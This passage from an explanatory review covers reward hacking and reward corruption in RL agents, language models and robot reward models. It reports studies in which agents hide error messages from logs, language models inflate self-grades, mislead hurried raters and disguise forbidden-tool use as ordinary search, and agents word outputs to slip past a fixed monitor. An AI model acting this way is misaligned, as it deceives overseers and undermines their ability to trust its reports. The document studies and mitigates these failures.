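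Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues tested this on a small gridworld with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles, worth 0.9 each, and its empty tiles were worth 0.1. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. With one goal tile, Q-learning observed an average reward of 0.923 but truly earned 0.0085, because it spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. In the same setting, the quantiliser with a threshold of 0.2 observed an average of 0.838 and truly earned 0.378.

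| Average true reward | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | 0.0085 | 0.031 | 0.0092 |
| Softmax Q-learning (more random actions) | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Even choice among the goal and corrupt tiles (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

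The quantiliser's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 around the average of 0.378. This is expected, because the agent picks one tile, stays there, and earns either about 0.9 or almost nothing.

The last row gives what an agent would earn if it chose evenly among all the tiles with high readings. With two or four goal tiles, the quantiliser came close to this. With one goal tile, it did much worse at the two higher thresholds, even though the agent as defined would choose between the same two tiles at all three. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance over 100 runs, so the cause is probably in how the program estimated the rewards. For this board, the formula gives a threshold of 0.8 and a guaranteed true reward of 0.64, but the guarantee does not apply because most of the tiles are worth only 0.1.

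In most real tasks, an agent cannot collect reward by standing still. For these, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues define a general quantiliser, which chooses among policies that get their reward from different states. Otherwise, the policies might all get their reward from the same state, whose reading could be false. The agent would have to evaluate every policy, which is impractical, and the guarantee is weak if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states. Still, they expect quantilisation to work in the boat-racing game where an agent circled a lagoon instead of finishing the course. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent that accepted a 20% lower score could choose from many ways to race as intended.

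Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea on three harder tasks, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but received reward for leaning forward, and a standard algorithm learned to lean until it fell over. The quantilisers had higher true scores than the reward maximisers in all three tasks. But they did clearly better than an agent that imitated all the demonstrations only in the hopping task, and somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where Carey's theory offered a guarantee. The theory requires a limit on how far the reward can underestimate true performance, and plain imitation has the better guarantee when there is no such limit.

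Taylor also found that quantilisers perform poorly when they have to choose repeatedly. If each choice can make a harmful action ten times as likely, three choices can make a harmful sequence 1,000 times as likely.

More recent theory also supports limiting how hard an agent optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a capable enough agent maximising an imperfect reward does worse than one acting on no information, unless the reward's specification contains an astronomical amount of information. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some imperfect reward lets it do better than the uninformed agent.

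Restricting the agent's choice of policies can have a similar effect. A substitute reward is unhackable if no change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems about when such rewards exist. If the agent can adjust its policy freely, the only unhackable rewards are those that rank policies exactly as the true reward does and trivial ones that rate all policies the same. If it has to choose from a finite list, other unhackable rewards exist except in special cases, although the theorem doesn't give a method for finding one.

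### What if the agent cannot tell which state it is in?

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues assume that the agent always knows its state. Their first open question is what happens if the state is hidden or the signal that identifies it can also be corrupt. They also assume that the corruption function is fixed, which seems to exclude an agent that builds a delusion box around itself. Finally, they assume a finite number of states, so that the agent can visit them all.

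For the table-wiping robot, the first two assumptions are connected. The designer could include the napkin's position in the state, so that "spill under a napkin" is one state and "spill in view" is another. The corruption function then stays fixed even though the robot can change what its camera shows, because dropping the napkin moves the robot to a different state. But the robot then has to know whether there is a spill under the napkin, which its camera cannot show.

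Later work relaxes these assumptions one or two at a time. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) still assumes the state is known, but doesn't require safe states or a known limit on the number of corrupt ones. Instead, it assumes that true reward changes gradually from state to state, while corrupt readings differ sharply from those of neighbouring states. In the paper's gridworld, rewards rise by at most 1 per step towards the goal, so a corner that reads 11 beside tiles that read 6 and 7 must be corrupt. The algorithm marks such states and replaces their readings with cautious estimates based on the neighbours.

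An agent trained on the uncorrected readings earned a true reward of 48. An agent using the algorithm earned 64, the same as one trained on the true rewards, but it needed 1.8 times as many training episodes. On a second board, where the best route crossed corrupt tiles, it needed 2.1 times as many. The method depends on a good measure of distance between states. It would miss false readings that spread smoothly over a whole region, and it could treat a genuine reward as false if that reward is much higher than those around it.

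An agent can still learn when corruption varies over time, as long as its total amount C is limited. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) cites a regret bound like the earlier ones that holds even if an adversary corrupts both the rewards and the way the world responds to actions. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) proves a similar bound for an agent that learns from people and cares mainly about its worst outcomes. If the agent considers only the worst tenth of outcomes, the same amount of corruption adds ten times as much to the bound as it would if the agent weighed all outcomes equally. The algorithm has to know an upper limit on C, and the guarantee is again meaningless if the agent can use a trick in every episode.

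In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), rewards can be missing. For example, if a human supervisor leaves the room, the agent stops receiving rewards but should continue the same task. Like the corrupt reward model, this separates the true reward from what the agent receives. But a missing reward is easier to handle than a false one because the agent can see that it is missing.

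In the corrupt feedback Markov decision process of Kumar and colleagues, the agent sends a query along with each action. The corruption of the reply depends on the state that the action leads to, so the agent can cause the corruption itself. In REALab, their simulated version, the agent may see only part of the world, and the reward is stored as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. Moving one block makes the reward wrong until the program next writes a value, while moving the other makes every later reward wrong too. The corrupt feedback model describes the problem more realistically, but it has no general guarantee that an agent can learn the true reward.

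Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, combine a hidden state with actions that directly alter the observations used to compute the reward. They prove that manipulation is always the best policy for observed reward if some action produces the maximum reading of 1 in every state and honest actions yield at most some value r below 1 in expectation. Whatever the discount factor, the agent loses at least 1 − r in expected observed reward by taking a single honest step, because manipulation would have given it the maximum at that step and the honest step cannot lead to higher rewards later.

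One test used two small language models that answered questions and then graded their own answers. When the grade served as the reward, one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave its summaries grades of about 0.95, although their measured quality was only about 0.05. When an outside measure supplied the reward, quality was about 0.20. When the model still graded itself but the grade did not affect its reward, it overrated its summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade counted. Separating the grade from the reward thus removed much of the inflation, but not all. The test is simple because the model could write its own reward without falsifying any evidence.

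Larger language models already contain a good deal of information about what people want, which might supply the assumptions that the readings cannot, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models, including some of the most advanced, on a set of safety gridworlds rewritten as text. Even without further training, the models earned high observed reward but did poorly on the hidden objectives. Reinforcement learning on the observed reward widened the gap, because the models were competent enough to settle on a rewarding strategy before they found a safer one.

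## What happens when people score behaviour they only partly see?

A person who scores an agent's behaviour is part of the implemented reward function and, like a camera, has a limited view. Someone rating a robot from a video sees a few seconds of two-dimensional footage, and someone rating a software agent may see only its final report. The reward then depends on what the rater believes happened out of sight.

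### The hand in front of the camera

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari agents without giving them a reward function. Raters watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually within three to five seconds. A reward model learned to predict their choices using the formula

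probability of preferring clip 1 = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the model's predicted rewards, summed over each clip. The agent trained on these predicted rewards while the raters compared new clips of its behaviour.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that had to grasp an object. The robot instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the raters to be grasping the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the raters judge depth.

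The case does not show that the robot intended to trick anyone, although OpenAI writes that such policies "trick the evaluators". The hand could have reached the pose by chance in a few early clips, and training would have reinforced it once raters preferred those clips. To look for intent, a researcher could move the camera and check whether the hand moves back between the camera and the object without further training, but OpenAI describes no such test.

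*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) ran a comparable test on a language model, giving copies of it opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards. Some copies believed that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership demands honesty, and others believed the reverse. In a version from late in reinforcement learning, this belief strongly affected how often the model fabricated reports and broke promises. When it believed that the grader rewards honesty, it broke its promise only 9% of the time. The belief made only a small difference in an earlier version. Nobody has shown that the robot hand's behaviour depended on a belief about its grader.

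### How the rater's belief enters the reward

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when raters see only part of what happens. The agent produces a sequence of states s with true return G(s), which is its total intended reward. The rater sees only a log of s and forms a belief B, which assigns a probability to each sequence that could have produced the log. The rater then judges the log by its average return under this belief:

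apparent return of s = sum over all sequences s′ of B(s′ | log of s) × G(s′)

If each sequence always produces the same log, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns this apparent return, up to a constant, and trains the policy to maximise it. The apparent return can overestimate or underestimate the true return.

Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it increases both the average overestimation and the average apparent return. It shows overjustification if it reduces the average underestimation but also reduces the true return. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on the details of past work, which leaves the supervisor better informed but leaves no time to plan the next steps.

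They prove that if the policy that looks best differs from the one that is best, it must show at least one of these faults. The proof starts from an identity that holds for every policy on average:

apparent return − true return = overestimation − underestimation

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the best policy, so its apparent return minus its true return is larger. Its overestimation must therefore be higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation must be lower, which is overjustification. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

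### A failure that looks better hidden

In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1. It can then try to install CUDA, software for computing on graphics cards. Success is worth 10 and failure is worth −5. The agent can also add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log, and a hidden failure is worth −6. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time.

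If the log shows the driver but not CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the driver, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. If a rater thinks these are equally likely, they value the log at −2.

| Strategy | True return | Apparent return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

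Standard RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, and hiding an error can look better even than fixing it. Suppose that after a failure the agent could make a repair that carries its own penalty and brings the total to −3, with the error and the repair both in the log. Hiding the failure would appear to be worth −2, but its true value is −5.

With these rewards, hiding errors looks better than logging them whenever the rater's suspicion of a hidden failure is below 5/6. More suspicion can cause a different problem, called overjustification. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the driver, for a return of 1. But to a rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, stopping looks worth −4.4, so the agent learns to attempt the CUDA installation and log the likely failure, for a true return of −2.5. If the chance of success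 is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion makes standard RLHF choose to stop, because hiding errors produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, and so always looks better.

### When feedback reveals the true return

A designer who knew the rater's belief could account for it when learning the reward. Lang and colleagues prove that perfect feedback then determines the true return, up to a constant, unless some other reward function would give each log the same average value under that belief as the true one does.

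The CUDA example does not meet this condition. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the rater's feedback depends only on the average value of the two cases. If the rater considers them equally likely, true returns of 11 in both cases fit the feedback, but so do returns of −9 without suppression and 31 with it. An agent that learned the second pair would suppress errors.

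In another example, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Successfully installing NumPy leaves the same log as not trying to, so the rater scores that log by averaging over the two cases. But one can infer the value of installing Python and stopping from other logs, and then use the average to work out the value of installing NumPy.

In four simulated settings based on these examples, standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version that used the rater's exact belief found it in three, failing only in the CUDA case in the table. One of the three successes was luck, because its feedback was also ambiguous. Without ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred return.

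### Raters with three minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people. They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general user preferences. They rewarded the programming model if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

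Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten programming students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
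| Wrong judgements, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly improved. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed the students' own tests despite being wrong. A detector that worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did little better than chance on the programming model.

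The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models received no passages at all. As a result, the policy could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models had no way to check its answers.

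Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the hacking did not return, so the cuts alone do not explain the original result. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although the code had also cut about a third of the programming problems.

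In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that cutting long inputs is common and that they withheld the passages to imitate hurried raters. The human evaluations still show that people accepted more wrong outputs from these models after training, but not what RLHF does when the model and its reward function have the information they need.

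### Tests in 2026

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models with automated raters that mainly judged outcomes. In a search task, the models could use a forbidden tool that supplied the right answers. Their use of it rose from less than 1% of the time before training to at least 99.7% afterwards. Only 5% to 15% of the trained models' answers relied on the tool while presenting the result as ordinary web search.

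Reward training did not always increase deception. In a role-playing task where the models could admit or conceal a mistake or a hidden goal, their deception rates were between 69% and 88% before training. The rate rose to 93% in one model but fell from 69% to 31% in the largest.

These experiments support the theory that training exploits whatever a rater fails to check, but the raters were automated. The evidence on human raters depends partly on who gives the feedback. Chandna and colleagues accept that RLHF creates an incentive to mislead people and note that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on their users' feedback. But they doubt that the 2024 experiment shows how large the effect is with hired raters.

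### Tampering or a rater's mistake?

Deceptive inflation includes both input tampering and misreadings. The CUDA agent tampers with the input if the designer expected errors to reach the log, because it changes what the log shows after a failure. The NumPy agent can inflate its apparent return without touching the log. If the rater is 90% sure that silence means NumPy is installed, the agent learns not to install it. The log is normal and accurate, but the rater draws the wrong conclusion from it.

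The search agents that used the forbidden tool without disguising it exploited a gap in what the raters checked. Those that described the result as ordinary search also gave a false account, which is input tampering if the rater relies on it as evidence. When a wrong program passes a student's few tests, that is a case of misreading, because the test results are genuine.

The robot hand case is harder to classify. The image was accurate, but the hand blocked the view, so the image looked much the same whether or not the hand held the object. This was input tampering if the designer expected the clips to show the grip clearly, but a misreading by the raters if the designer regarded such views as a normal part of grasping.

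An agent may also hide information for reasons other than deception. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, an assistant that shares the person's goal sometimes suppresses observations to find out what the person prefers. It no longer has this reason if the person can state their preferences directly. A missing log entry is therefore not enough to show deception.

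### Better views, better models of raters, and help from other models

The white lines in the robot task were an easy way to give raters a better view. Raters can also wait to see what follows an action before judging it. *RLHS* (2025) proves that if they see enough of what follows, their choices can come arbitrarily close to those of someone who sees the entire future. The proof assumes that raters choose according to a formula like the one Christiano and colleagues used. Waiting helps only if the later observations show what really happened. For example, watching a napkin for longer may not reveal the spill underneath.

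*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes crediting feedback to the behaviour the rater thinks they saw. If a robot hand is only in front of a ball, but the rater approves because they believe it has grasped the ball, the approval should count towards grasping and not towards being in front of the ball. This requires the designer to know what the rater believed and the learning system to have access to information about what really happened.

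Since nobody can list everything a rater might believe, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a large pretrained model, which may be rich enough to express the rater's concepts. They have not tested this. The designer cannot learn the rater's beliefs from the same feedback alone because, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, different combinations of goals and errors can produce identical choices.

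Other models can help raters, but they can also mislead them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked people to judge AI answers, half of which were wrong. The answers people accepted were wrong much more often when they saw only arguments for an answer than in the other conditions, and least often when they saw arguments for and against.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to alternate between solving mathematics problems and criticising solutions, while a weaker AI judge decided whether each solution was correct. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Accuracy reached 77.3% when a program checked the answers instead, so debate closed about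 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the program.

The critic needed a word limit because, in early trials without one, it won almost every debate by writing at length, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

Li and colleagues instead trained a monitor that reads the agent's complete record. The monitor has to quote evidence for each accusation, and a separate model checks it before the agent receives a penalty. Agents found wording that escaped a fixed monitor, and one model still used the forbidden tool 99.7% of the time. When the monitor kept learning, use of the tool fell to 0.0% in all three models, and deception in the role-playing task fell to between 6% and 9%. A monitor smaller than the agent worked about as well.

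How much a critic can help depends on how much of the record it sees. In the mathematics debates, the critic saw the same written solution as the judge, so it could point out mistakes the judge had missed. A critic that saw only the CUDA log could not report an error message missing from that log.

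## What happens when a model scores robots from camera images?

People can score only a limited number of robot attempts by hand, and a single training run in the drawer experiments below took 5,040 attempts. Engineers therefore increasingly use a vision-language model to score attempts from a few camera frames and a written instruction.

### From frames to a score

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built a reward model of this kind on a pretrained vision-language model. Robometer takes an instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", and eight frames from a video. For each frame, it estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1 and the probability that the robot has completed the task. Either number can serve as the reward.

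Robometer learns about progress from expert videos, where the label rises steadily with time, so a frame halfway through gets 0.5. Failed attempts have no such labels, so the training program trains the model to pick the better of two videos. It also makes artificial failures by playing part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work. To tie the reward to the instruction, it pairs videos with instructions for other tasks and sets their progress to 0.

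Lee and colleagues' RoboReward model gives a single score from 1 to 5 at the end of each attempt. A 1 means nothing relevant to the instruction has changed, and a 5 means the final state meets every requirement.

A policy in training tends to find whatever errors such a model makes. It tries thousands of variations, and each update favours the high-scoring ones, even when the scores are wrong. The policy also drifts towards behaviour absent from the reward model's training videos, where the model's scores are less reliable.

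In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used an off-the-shelf vision-language model to score a simulated robot on a nut-assembly task. The model often labeled the task a success while the robot was still partway through it. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. Measuring true success would have revealed this immediately.

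### The wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the failure is harder to notice because the robot also gets better at its task. A simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it is already partly open. If the robot fails the task and pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure. The simulator tracks every drawer's position, so the researchers could measure outcomes without relying on the reward model.

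The initial policy, which had learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained copies of it with different rewards. One was Robometer's success probability at the last frame. Another, which they used as the true reward, was how far the middle drawer had really opened.

| Reward used in training | Success in simulation (change in points) | Wrong drawer in simulation (change in points) | Success on a real robot | Wrong drawer on a real robot |
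| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (initial policy) | – | – | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 | not tested | not tested |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | 20.0% | 10.0% |

These runs differed only in their reward, so the reward must have caused the extra wrong-drawer openings. Over five runs with each reward, the rate of wrong-drawer openings was 9.2 points higher with Robometer than with the true reward, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 13 points. After three more runs with each, the difference over all eight was 8.3 points.

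Luo and colleagues tested the simulation-trained policies on a real robot arm without further training, running 120 trials per condition. The policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer almost three times as often as the initial policy did. The gap between these policies and those trained on true completion was 14.2 points, with a wide interval of about 4 to 25.

Robometer's developers recommend a somewhat different reward, which penalizes every step and ends the attempt once the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a large set of simulated drawer attempts, the probability exceeded this threshold in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes. It also did so earlier in the failures, after 236 steps on average instead of 295. Because each step reduces the total reward, opening the wrong drawer tended to yield more reward than doing the task. Training on this reward raised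 wrong-drawer failures by 11.1 points and success by 5.7.

### Why the usual checks passed

Before training, an engineer would usually check whether the reward model can tell successes from failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer had a good overall AUROC of 0.850, but it got only 0.539, hardly better than chance, when successes were compared only with wrong-drawer failures.

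The overall figure is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer openings and 352 were other failures, in which the robot mostly achieved little. Robometer separated successes from these other failures with an AUROC of .914, so

overall AUROC = (72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 = .850.

The easy cases make up 83% of the average and hide the poor result on the rest.

The success rate, the usual check during training, rose. To see where the new outcomes came from, Luo and colleagues used a separate set of runs that started from a policy already trained on learned rewards, and compared the same test attempts before and after training on Robometer. Of the attempts that had failed without opening the wrong drawer, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes. Training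 was mostly turning other failures into openings of either the correct or the wrong drawer, so the rising success rate didn't reveal the new wrong-drawer failures.

Robometer seems to detect that a drawer is opening but not whether it is the drawer named in the instruction. Luo and colleagues rescored stored videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all scores fell to almost zero. With "open the top drawer", videos of the middle drawer opening should have scored low, but their average rose from .68 to .75, while videos of the top drawer opening stayed near .60. RoboReward also failed this test, giving an average of 4.91 out of 5 to videos of the middle drawer and 4.83 to videos of the top one.

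Both models had been trained on videos paired with wrong instructions, but that was not enough here. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

In an earlier study, Lee and colleagues trained simulated robots with reward models of varying accuracy and found that more accurate models produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. That finding seems to conflict with these results, but both can be true, because Lee and colleagues measured only success, and success did rise in the drawer task. Average accuracy may predict how often a robot will succeed but not what it will do when it fails.

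### Which outcomes become more frequent?

A standard result about reinforcement learning explains the pattern. Training often aims for high reward while penalising the policy for moving too far from where it started:

maximise (expected reward) − β × (distance from the initial policy).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the sum of p × log(p/p₀) over all possible attempts, where p is an attempt's probability under the new policy and p₀ is its probability under the initial one. When β is small, the policy can change a lot.

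At the optimum, moving a little probability from one attempt to another cannot improve the total. The quantity r − β × log(p/p₀), where r is the attempt's reward, must therefore be the same for every attempt. Solving for p gives

p = p₀ × exp(r/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus reweights what the policy already did, and each attempt's weight grows exponentially with its score.

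If β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The new share of an outcome, such as opening the wrong drawer, is then approximately

old share × (1 + (mean score of the outcome − mean score of all attempts)/β).

An outcome becomes more frequent if its mean score is above the overall mean. It doesn't have to outscore success.

Suppose a robot has three possible outcomes with the invented scores below, and β is 0.5. The mean score is 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.65 × 0.15, or about 0.32.

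| Outcome | Old share | Score | exp(score/0.5) | Old share × weight | New share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 20% | 0.65 | 3.67 | 0.73 | 34.8% |
| Wrong drawer | 15% | 0.60 | 3.32 | 0.50 | 23.6% |
| Other failure | 65% | 0.15 | 1.35 | 0.88 | 41.6% |

Success and wrong-drawer openings both become more common, while other failures become less common, even though the reward model correctly ranks success highest. If the reward were 1 for success and 0 for everything else, the same calculation would give 64.9% success and only 6.6% wrong-drawer openings.

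The real scores were similar. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer gave successes an average of .64, wrong-drawer failures .61 and all attempts .32.

Harder optimisation can reduce success. Suppose that opening the wrong drawer in the example scores 0.70, slightly more than success. With β at 0.5, both outcomes still become more common. With β at 0.02, only the highest scores matter, so the robot opens the wrong drawer in about 90% of attempts and succeeds in 10%, half its starting rate. Something similar happened when Luo and colleagues restricted training to choosing among 24 fixed noise sequences, which the robot's policy turned into movements. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

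The formula is exact only for the best policy under this penalty. It also covers only behaviour that the initial policy already shows, whereas training the whole policy can produce new behaviour. For the drawer runs with Robometer, it predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2 points. The measured rises over all eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula was less accurate for a reward based on a separately trained success classifier, where it predicted a 33-point rise in success and the actual rise was 16.

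### A prediction about coloured cubes

Because the rule needs only the initial policy's attempts, Luo and colleagues could test it before training. In their second task, the robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube is next to it.

The initial policy picks a cube largely by its position, so stacking the decoy takes the place of stacking the target. The decoy's score therefore has to be compared with the target's, not just with the overall mean. The rule predicts that the outcome with the higher mean score will become more common.

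Robometer gave a stack a higher score when the cube came from the second of the two positions, whichever cube was there. With a nearly red decoy in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that training on these scores would increase how often the robot stacked the wrong cube, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%. Training on true success eliminated these errors.

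They then swapped the cubes' positions. The rule predicted no increase, and wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to 0 while success reached 88%. An engineer who tested only this arrangement would have concluded that the reward model could tell the cubes apart, but the robot had mostly learned to take the cube from the favoured position. The rule also correctly predicted no increase in a third setting, where the target was back in the first position and the decoy was sometimes nearly red and sometimes blue.

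The swapped arrangement also shows how the check can mislead. Decoy stacks there averaged .52, well above the mean of .34 for all attempts. If Luo and colleagues had used the comparison from the drawer task, they would have predicted an increase that did not happen. Anyone applying the check has to know which outcomes the policy can replace with which others.

With the right comparison, the prediction was correct in all nine studies where the whole policy was trained, and seven of the nine predictions were made before training. The check needs only 120 to 512 attempts and their outcomes. A simulator provides the outcomes automatically, and on a real robot a person can label that many videos. But the check works only for outcomes that the engineer has named, so someone has to think of the wrong-object failure first.

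### Putting the other objects back

If opening the wrong drawer earns its score because the upper drawer moved, the reward should ignore that movement. Luo and colleagues make it do so by rendering the video again. After each attempt, the program restores the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and takes new pictures. Robometer then scores these pictures with the original instruction.

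In the re-rendered images of a wrong-drawer failure, the robot appears to pull at nothing. The mean score for these failures fell from .61 to .19, below the new overall mean of .27, while the mean for successes stayed at .61. Training on the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. On the real robot, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

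Two controls help explain why this worked. When the program rendered the pictures again without moving anything back, wrong-object failures still increased, so the second rendering alone did not account for the improvement. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm, reduced successes on the drawer task from 88 to 25 out of 512. Of the initial policy's 88 successes, 85 had nudged another drawer that far.

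Re-rendering needs a simulator that tracks the position of every object, which could often check success directly. Re-rendering is therefore most useful when success is hard to define but the objects are easy to list. It can also hide side effects, which these tasks don't test. If a robot knocks over a vase that the instruction doesn't mention, the program stands the vase up again before scoring, so the reward cannot discourage the accident.

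### Perceived success and true success

The drawer policies started with some skill. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on a harder problem, in which robots began with random movements and learned only from the models' scores. It used 40 tasks, such as opening a window or picking up a can, in four simulators and on a real robot.

The paper's own model, SOLE-R1, receives the goal, the first frame, the most recent frames and its previous estimate. It writes a short explanation of what has changed and gives a progress score from −100 to 100. With these scores as the only reward, robots reached at least 50% success on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with 7 using GPT-5 and 5 using Gemini. The general models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may judge video better. Robometer and RoboReward produced almost no success outside one simulator, though their developers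 had not designed them for learning from scratch.

For each task, Schroeder and colleagues compared true success with perceived success, which is the progress implied by the model's scores. When GPT-5 or Gemini failed to teach a task, perceived success was usually high and true success close to zero, so the robot had learned to get good scores without doing the task. When SOLE-R1 failed, both were usually low. Its scores were too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from, but they did not reward the wrong behavior.

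The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the failures by their main cause. For GPT-5, 42% of failures came from reporting success that the images contradicted, for instance by mistaking a hidden object for a lifted one. That error caused 9% of SOLE-R1's failures. Its most common problem, at 34%, was missing brief events such as a first contact or the release of a latch. These percentages are rough because the 100 attempts were spread over several models.

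Further experiments suggest that SOLE-R1 resists reward hacking partly because it was trained on failures and on general spatial reasoning. The researchers made realistic failure videos by inserting random actions into successful demonstrations. When they trained a version without these failures, using only successful videos, some of them played partly backwards, reward hacking increased substantially. Robots learned to hover near an object or to hide a failure from view. Removing the general training in spatial reasoning also increased hacking. Removing the written explanations instead made the scores flatter and less useful for learning.

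### How common are false positives, and what reduces them?

The rate of false positives depends heavily on the model and the task. Lee and colleagues compared scores from 22 models with human-verified scores on a scale from 1 to 5. The largest version of RoboReward was off by 0.67 on average, GPT-5 by 0.81 and the worst model by 1.61. These averages include scores that were too low as well as too high.

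Training on failures helped here too. Most robot datasets contain mainly successes, so Lee and colleagues turned successful videos into failures by cutting them short or by pairing them with instructions the robot had not carried out. Adding these examples reduced the average error of the smaller RoboReward model from 1.45 to 0.85.

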